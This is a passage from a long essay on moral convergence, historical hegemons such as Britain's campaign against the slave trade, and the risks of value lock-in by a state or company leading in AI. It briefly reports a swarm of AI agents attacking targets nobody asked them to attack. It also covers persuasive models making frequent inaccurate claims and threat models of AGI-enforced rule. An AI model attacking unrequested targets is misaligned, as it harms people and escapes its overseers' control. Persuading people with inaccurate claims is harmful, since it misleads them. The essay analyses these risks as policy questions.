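Hanson thinks wealth explains most of the change. Surveys show that national values vary along two main dimensions, one of which is closely related to average income. Richer countries score higher on it, countries move up as they grow richer, and unusual jumps in income come with unusual jumps in values. Hanson says this dimension covers many of the changes Huemer describes. He believes wealth mostly causes the values, just as it causes countries to have more roads and televisions.

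He also argues that steady trends do not look like learning. Ideally rational people cannot predict which way their own opinions will move. If they expect next year's evidence to make them more opposed to slavery, they should already be more opposed to it now. Their beliefs should therefore change unpredictably as new evidence arrives, but support for liberal values has grown fairly steadily. This is a weak objection to Huemer, who never claimed that societies learn in an ideal way. If people cling to what they were taught as children, even a sudden discovery will spread gradually as one generation replaces another.

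The evidence on wealth is harder for Huemer to answer. Jackson and Medvedev found that similar income was the best predictor of similar values in nearly every survey wave. But wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, yet acceptance of homosexuality rose much more in Canada. The Netherlands was also rich in the eighteenth century but had no abolitionist movement comparable to Britain's.

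Even if wealth causes liberal values, those values could still be correct. People who are safe and well fed may find it easier to think fairly about strangers. Or they may just lose interest in norms that once helped poor societies survive. Agreement among ten rich societies does not settle which explanation is right, because the same cause affected all ten.

Cofnas offers an explanation that depends less on wealth. Most people dislike being bullied, enslaved or killed, and when they gain enough power they demand better treatment. Hunter-gatherers did this when they stopped any one man from dominating the band. Farming brought back large hierarchies, and armies made them hard to resist, so liberal norms returned only slowly. Then, as governments got better at preventing violence, people became less used to it and more easily upset by it. They also found it easier to sympathise with people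 outside their own group.

On this account, rights spread from group to group because each group wants them for itself. Massachusetts adopted a constitution in 1780 declaring that all men are born free and equal. An enslaved woman known as Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, heard it read aloud, sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why white colonists, if they had discovered a truth about human equality, did not apply it to their slaves at once. Huemer could reply that Locke's tolerance was incomplete too, and that people often see only part of a truth. But self-interest explains why reformers so often failed to extend their principles where they stood to lose by it.

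This explanation works well for slave revolts and independence movements. It works less well for the hundreds of thousands of British petitioners who were in no danger of enslavement, or for the campaign against footbinding, which was not organised by the young girls whose feet were bound. Gay people are a small minority everywhere, so the majority's self-interest does not explain why some countries repealed laws against homosexuality. In these cases Cofnas has to rely on sympathy, which he thinks evolved because it helped our ancestors to raise children and exchange favours. He concludes that his account removes convergence as evidence for moral realism, though realism could still be true.

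Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks this argument succeeds only against the kind of realism that takes moral facts to be independent of what anyone wants. Other realists hold that moral truths are truths about what serves people's long-term interests, including their interest in those they care about. On this view, oppressed people have reason to resist, and their resistance gives oppressors a reason to treat them better. The Jamaican revolt of 1831–32 and the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 fit this pattern. The process Cofnas describes is then roughly what this kind of realism predicts, and convergence would be evidence for it.

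Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders benefit from oppression all their lives, which raises the serious question of whether the moral rules apply to them. On his view, the case against slavery seems to depend partly on whether slaves can make trouble for their owners, and a ruler who could never be overthrown would have much less reason to treat anyone well. Yet most people who condemn slavery think it would be just as wrong if no slave could ever rebel.

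### Right norms with bad histories

A norm can be right even if people adopted it under threat. Children who learned their multiplication tables from a teacher with a cane still learned the correct answers, although their agreement was no evidence that the tables were correct. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

The odds in the invented example show why. If a government would have signed a treaty under threat whether or not the norm was right, its signature multiplies the odds by one, so the observer has no new reason to think the norm is right or wrong. Brazil's surrender in 1850 therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence against the slave trade, but it doesn't support the slave trade either.

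A norm's history can count against it if the process that spread it favours wrong norms over right ones. A ruler who decides what schools teach has a reason to promote a duty of obedience, and might promote it most eagerly where people have good grounds to disobey. It therefore helps to check whether the people who spread a norm gained from it. Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it money, so greed is a poor explanation, though prestige or religious fear may still have been motives.

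To judge the two norms that Britain spread, we have to look at the reasons for them. The fact that slaves kept escaping is evidence against slavery. Section 377's defenders failed to show that it served a legitimate purpose, which counts against the ban on gay sex. Both arguments would be just as good if only one country accepted them.

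## What the record implies for a state or company that leads in AI

A state or company far ahead in AI might have much more influence over what people believe than Britain had in 1807 or the Allies had in 1945. This is less worrying if people who think carefully enough would all arrive at the same values anyway, because it would then matter much less who is in charge.

### Would good reflection bring everyone to the same values?

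William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of turning out well. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who reflect well enough will agree about what makes the future good.
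2. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will help people reflect much better than they can now and will correct their factual mistakes.
3. The people in power will be so rich that they can satisfy their selfish wishes and still have almost everything left, so even a weak desire to do good will decide how they use most of it.
4. Whoever is in power, even a dictator, will therefore probably find out what is best and do it.

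MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this argument. They think today's moral agreement is poor evidence for the first step, partly because so much of it came from pressure. Their examples include Mormon polygamy, Britain's campaign against slavery, and democracy in Germany and Japan.

Shared circumstances explain more of the agreement. People with very different philosophies want health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want can both support building a hospital. With far more powerful technology, they might disagree completely. The first might want to create beings who live in permanent bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would consider such lives nearly worthless.

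People have also done little moral reflection so far. Their views may be similar only because they started out similar and have not changed much, so the similarity is no reason to expect them to agree after much more reflection.

This analogy assumes that reflection has no particular destination. If good reasons pull people towards the same conclusions, people who start with very different views should move closer together. Opposition to slavery is some evidence that this happens, since Pennsylvania Quakers, the rebels of Saint-Domingue and the Moroccan scholar al-Nasiri reached it by different routes. But slavery may be an unusually easy case because slaves could escape, revolt and describe what had happened to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens cannot do this, and that a company could design digital minds that enjoy serving and never complain. What Elizabeth Anderson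 calls contention contributed much to the fight against slavery, but it would not help such beings unless others took up their cause.

The second and third steps depend on motives that a ruler may lack. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and a ruler could do the same with a superintelligent adviser. Wealth may not make people much more generous. The essay estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without shrinking them, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that amount.

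The argument would still fail if moral realism were true. Moral truths may be so far from what people want that a ruler would ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are no moral truths, nothing guarantees that people with different starting points will reach the same moral views. Even two people who both wanted to create as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which minds and experiences produce the most.

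The standard in this reply is very high, because MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. A dictator who ended hunger and torture might fall far short of that and still do better than most governments in history. So the reply undermines the hope that any reflective ruler would create a nearly ideal world, but it does not show that such a ruler would be terrible.

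There are more ordinary reasons to distrust a dictator. One is Anderson's point that power over others biases moral judgement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that those who seek absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to opposing views.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who disagree. Suppose most people want a pleasant, ordinary society in our own galaxy, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the minority gets the distant galaxies, both groups could have nearly everything they want. But this only works if the minority has something to bargain with, so a hegemon that held all the power would remove the main way MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a very good future to come about. Trade also fails if groups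 can gain by threatening to do what others find most horrible.

### Amodei's carrot and stick

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed an "entente strategy" for spreading democracy. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI by securing its chip supply, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use this lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and would offer a carrot, a share in AI's benefits, to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would become isolated, until they did better by accepting the same bargain than by competing with a stronger opponent.

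Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. The coalition would give people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments could not block. He thinks it would probably not need its own propaganda, because people with free information and better lives would tend to choose democracy.

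The proposal has since changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei pays more attention to what democracies might do with such power. He proposes that they use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He also lists AI companies among the possible threats, since they could use their products to "brainwash" their customers. But he goes further than in the 2024 essay by suggesting that people may not be able to accept autocracy at all once AI is powerful enough.

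In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei still wants to preserve the American lead, so the strategy has changed more in speed than in aim.

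The main argument for the strategy is that the alternative is worse. If someone is going to lead in AI, a coalition of elected governments with courts and a free press is more likely to let people object than the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that AI could remove this need. A coalition that gave up its lead might cede it to a government that has already used facial recognition and other surveillance to control Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

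The record also suggests that rewards can lead states to change their laws, as membership conditions did for the minority laws that Kelley studied. A share in very fast economic growth and in cures for major diseases might be a larger reward than EU membership.

But Kelley measured laws, and the candidate countries already had elections and wanted to join a group of neighbouring countries. Under Amodei's strategy, the coalition would ask some rulers to give up power altogether. Downes and Monten found that even removing a leader by force did little, on average, to spread democracy. An autocrat who holds elections in return for AI services has a reason to make them unfair. The coalition would then have to accept sham elections or withdraw medicines from people who never chose their government.

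It is also unclear how China would respond while the coalition tried to get ahead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes a critic who faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like aggression to the other. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks what a "lead" means, how long it would have to last, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to be decisive. The physicist Max Tegmark had raised the problem of control soon after the 2024 essay, arguing that nobody wins a race to build something they cannot control.

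The strategy also has a legitimacy problem. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that AI risks cross borders, so a closed group of states would lack both the means to verify what others are doing and the standing to tell them what to do. A letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), adds that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who describe it as a grave danger. Amodei's company also stands to gain from some of these policies, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully but does not refute them.

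The case for stopping any autocracy from getting a decisive lead is stronger than the case for using a democratic lead to convert everyone else. Stopping an autocracy requires only that the coalition be able to defend itself, while converting other countries requires them to adopt democracy because refusing would leave them poor and outgunned. They would be about as free to refuse as Brazil was in 1850. The free flow of information is the most defensible part of the plan because it gives people more to weigh without requiring them to agree. That would no longer be true if the coalition used the same channels to decide what people heard.

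### Five limits on earlier hegemons

MacAskill uses "lock-in" for events after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. A locked-in society may still change, but only within a narrow range. Past hegemons sometimes wanted to fix other people's values permanently, but never managed it. Several limits prevented this, and advanced AI might weaken each of them.

Cost was one of these limits. Suppressing other countries' slave trade took a tiny share of Britain's income, yet many MPs still voted to end the campaign. Taxpayers can refuse to keep funding an unpopular policy, and soldiers can refuse to keep fighting for it. They would lose much of this influence if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, ran the factories and the army, because a ruler could then pay for a campaign without anyone's labour. However, AI still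 needs chips and electricity, and a parliament that controls spending on data centres could limit what a government does with them, but only if it acts before the government no longer needs parliament.

Hegemons have also depended on local cooperation. Britain needed Brazilian officials to make the ban on the slave trade effective, and Japanese reformers did much of the work of changing family law under the occupation. Local officials could quietly ignore an order, as many did in Tunis after abolition.

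MacAskill, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a hegemon might use AGI to enforce a constitution. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that AGI authority over every police and military robot. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places in case an enemy destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, the hegemon could reload the original to check whether they still followed the constitution as first intended. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the justices disagreed about what the US Constitution meant.

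This plan works only if people can give an AI a goal and be sure that the AI will keep it. The attack by OpenAI's agents suggests that companies cannot yet do this reliably. If they learn how, governments could still choose to preserve the need for cooperation. Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button" and suggests that branches of government other than the executive should help to oversee autonomous weapons. Requiring many people to approve an order would restore some of the restraint that reluctant officials used to provide. A ruler with enough loyal machines could ignore this requirement, so it would have to be built into the machines.

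Rivals limited Britain more than its own moral scruples did, since the United States and France could refuse to let it search their ships. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how one AI project could escape this limit. If AGI can improve itself very quickly, a small lead could soon become an enormous one. The leading project might then automate most of the economy, build its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival AI. It would in effect become a world government, even if nobody had planned it.

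How likely this is depends on how fast AI would improve, how long the improvement would last, and whether the leader could manage without foreign suppliers. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's. That may be a long time if AI is improving itself, even if it is short in ordinary politics. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold the parts needed to make advanced chips, until the leader shared its models. Amodei doubts that it would be safe to rely on nuclear weapons to deter conquest, because a very capable AI might find submarines, attack warning satellites, or take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without ever giving it a clear moment to respond.

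If rival powers survived, they would protect countries from one another, but not necessarily protect people from their own rulers. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could hold their territory indefinitely and impose their own values at home. Rivals helped norms spread partly because people could see how others lived and sometimes move there. If each power cut its people off from the others, some diversity of values would survive, but people would reflect very little on those values.

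In many of the cases where reflection played a part, opponents could argue back, as British slaveholders did in Parliament and Christian groups did before India's Supreme Court. Amodei expects that powerful AI could read most of the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so directly. MacAskill argues that most future minds will probably be AI systems that someone has designed, and that a ruler could design them to approve of the regime. Nobody in such a society would want to rebel, so the ruler would not need secret police.

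Laws against mass surveillance and AI propaganda would help keep opponents able to respond, and so would a choice of AI systems that no single government or company controls. The second safeguard is probably harder to undo quietly, because people notice when the only competing system shuts down but may not notice when the one system everybody uses begins to leave things out.

Finally, past hegemons declined. Germans and Mormons changed their views largely because new generations grew up, and Afghan women lost their legal rights because foreign soldiers left. MacAskill describes ways to avoid decline. A ruler might live indefinitely, or train an AI to imitate their personality and put copies of it in every important office. Followers might alter their minds so that they could never lose faith. Once people had made nearly every possible discovery, no new invention would disrupt the established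 order.

A government would not need all of this at the start. It might begin with enough control to be fairly sure of lasting ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods, each twice as long as the one before, would add up to more than 10,000 years.

Whether this would work depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. A regime with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the chance of surviving all ten is about 81 per cent. Past regimes rarely became safer as they aged, because founders died and circumstances changed, but the technologies MacAskill describes would make the risk fall.

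He concludes that this century will settle about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and it relies on several technologies that do not exist. The easiest protection against permanent rule is to give power for a fixed term and make sure someone else can enforce the limit. Once it becomes possible to design later generations, deliberately leaving them free to disagree would be harder but at least as important.

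### What experiments show about AI and opinion

Experiments can test how well AI changes people's minds, although so far only over short periods. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) assigned 900 people to short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without them, it was about as persuasive as the human opponents.

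*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Giving the models personal details about the participants made little difference here. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and telling it how to argue by as much as 27 per cent. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. The most persuasive setup moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, but about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

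Views about candidates are harder to change. Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a model that argued for one of the candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points on a 100-point scale towards Kamala Harris after talking to a model that favoured her. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

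People in these studies knew they were in a debate or a political discussion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) tested a less obvious kind of influence. More than 2,500 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some with an AI assistant whose suggested wording favoured one side. The views of those who used this assistant moved towards that side, and most of them did not notice the bias. Warning them about it did not prevent the change.

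These results fall far short of Amodei's prediction that AI could essentially brainwash many or most people. Participants agreed to take part, gave the model their attention for a few minutes and heard no reply from the other side. In ordinary politics, people can close the window or ask a different model. The topics were mostly policies and candidates on which many people have weak opinions, so a 16-point change on a tax proposal is weak evidence about whether an AI could make Kenyans accept homosexuality or Canadians reject it. The studies also don't show what years with a trusted assistant would do, which worries Amodei most.

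They do show that a system can persuade people without helping them to reflect. If nearly a third of the claims are wrong and nobody corrects them, people can reason well from what they hear and still reach the view the system's owner wanted. This can happen even in conversations like these, which looked like a weighing of reasons because they were full of evidence and the participants were free to disagree.

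AI might also make cultures more alike without anyone intending it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures, on topics such as a favourite food or festival. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences, and it tended to suggest pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival. Indians kept 25 per cent of the suggestions and Americans 19 per cent. The assistant made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

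The experiment measured writing in a single session, and an Indian who accepts a more American sentence about Diwali has not changed her religion or her view of marriage. A model trained mainly on Indian writing might have the opposite effect. Values diverged in Jackson and Medvedev's data despite the spread of American films and websites, so sharing a technology does not automatically produce shared values. But people did not use films to write their own letters and school essays. If billions of people use a few assistants for that, the assistants could spread habits of thought by something close to acculturation, even if users don't consciously look up to any group.

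### Judging agreement that AI helped to produce

Suppose that in 2045 almost everyone agrees on some moral question, after years of discussing it with AI advisers. The six tests could help show whether this agreement came from reflection, but a hegemon could make most of them useless.

| Test | Evidence of reflection | How AI could spoil the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | Societies with separately built AI systems reach the same view | Most people use one or two models trained on much the same text |
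| Timing | People held the view before the hegemon promoted it | The hegemon shapes opinion years before announcing its policy |
| Interests | The view is costly for the hegemon | The hegemon is so rich that few concessions cost it anything |
| Persistence | The view survives after the hegemon stops promoting it | The hegemon never has to stop |
| Private belief | People hold the view when nobody is checking | Surveillance leaves nowhere private, or someone designed the believers |
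| Right of reply | People can hear the other side, make their own case and refuse without serious loss | The adviser offers both sides but chooses a weak version of one |

Whether societies reached a norm independently would be especially easy to misjudge. If ten societies each consult the same AI adviser and automatically follow its verdict, their agreement counts as only one judgement. That judgement might still deserve great weight if the adviser reasons better than people do, but the number of people who agree with it would add almost no further support.

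The fact that a norm persists, or that people privately believe in it, was already weak evidence that they adopted it through reflection. With AI it might be no evidence at all, because a mind designed to believe something will believe it sincerely and permanently.

AI could also make some tests easier to pass honestly. A villager in inland China in 1910 had little chance of hearing a good argument against footbinding, or of discussing the practice with families in other provinces. An AI adviser could have given her both, in her own dialect and at no cost, and could have argued against her existing beliefs if she asked. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people running many separate processes of reflection from different starting points, which would provide the independent judgements that history mostly lacks. To test whether agreement was genuine, someone could give similar communities advisers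 with different training, including some that argue against the majority view, and see whether the communities still converged.

Right of reply should therefore matter even more here than in the historical cases. It has to cover the choice of adviser as well as the freedom to speak. If people can say anything they like but all learned the available arguments from a system the hegemon controls, they are less free to reject a norm than the delegates of 1948 were.

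### Proposals for keeping the question open

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) takes its title from MacAskill's word for a society that has not decided on its final values but is well placed to find good ones. MacAskill contrasts aiming for such a society with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias have usually looked terrible to later generations. Others prefer to solve one urgent problem at a time, which may not work when superintelligence brings many large problems at once. MacAskill compares a viatopia to a good education for a teenager who does not yet know what career to choose.

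It would have things useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. One version of the idea is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity debates what makes a good life before acting on a large scale.

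The idea is a good answer to the history of overconfident reformers, but MacAskill presents the list as provisional and leaves the institutions for later essays. The hardest part is deciding which arguments are better. A hegemon could sincerely say that its schools and AI advisers help good arguments win, while defining a good argument as one that supports its views. A viatopia also has to be hard to overturn, so its founders would have to lock in some rules to keep everything else open.

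Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is more specific, though its conclusions are tentative and concern only the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government. In that case, it argues, governments should run the project rather than a company, because company boards aren't designed to hold political power and a chief executive might outwit or ignore them. It recommends that several democracies share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It also recommends giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

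Voting shares would be fixed and would give larger countries more weight. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by rapidly creating digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much influence per person as the United States.

The founders should also make the arrangement temporary and set a date for negotiating a new one. The model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. This is the most useful of the proposals, because people would make the permanent decisions after they had learned more. But when Intelsat's members renegotiated, all of them still had armies and other ways to build satellites. If one member of an AGI project controlled the systems when the deadline came, the others might be unable to enforce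 it. The agreement would therefore need to divide control from the start, for example by requiring several governments to approve any change to the AI's instructions.

Forethought argues that admitting every country would add little diversity of moral views. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. It also worries that including countries where many people favour rule by a strong leader would increase the risk of dictatorship.

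Population is a poor measure of moral diversity. Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, so a coalition of rich democracies would leave out more disagreement than one would expect from its population. It would also repeat the main defect of the 1948 vote, which excluded colonised peoples. A better compromise might give outsiders the right to see proposals, object in public and delay permanent decisions, even if authoritarian governments had no formal control over the AI.

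### Diversity can also protect cruelty

Keeping values open also harms some people. If Britain had always respected other states' independence, as the judge in the *Le Louis* case required, it would have left hundreds of thousands more people to the slave traders. Afghan girls gain nothing from the world's moral diversity when their government forbids them to go to school. A hegemon that could easily stop such abuses, but chose to wait for the Taliban to change their views through reflection, would bear serious responsibility for the harm.

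MacAskill acknowledges a more general form of this worry, that refusing to lock in good values can seem reckless if it leaves open the chance that fascists will one day take power. But a fascist could use the same reasoning about the risk of democracy to justify locking in fascist values.

One answer is for a world authority to stop some practices without deciding what people may think about them. It could forbid slavery and torture, and guarantee that anyone may leave their country, while letting people argue that these rules are wrong. Unlike leaving every culture alone, this would protect people who are not allowed to object where they live. It would still be dominance over slaveholders and torturers, but the historical record gives no reason to think that such dominance is always a mistake. Britain's pressure on Brazil, for example, did much more good than harm.

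But even a short list of rules is dangerous if nobody can revise it. MacAskill warns that minimal moral norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in, and the people who write the list may be badly wrong about what belongs on it. In 1860 British officials were using warships to stop the slave trade and a new criminal code to punish sex between men, and they saw both as part of spreading civilisation. If they'd had machines that could enforce their laws forever, both policies would still be in force.
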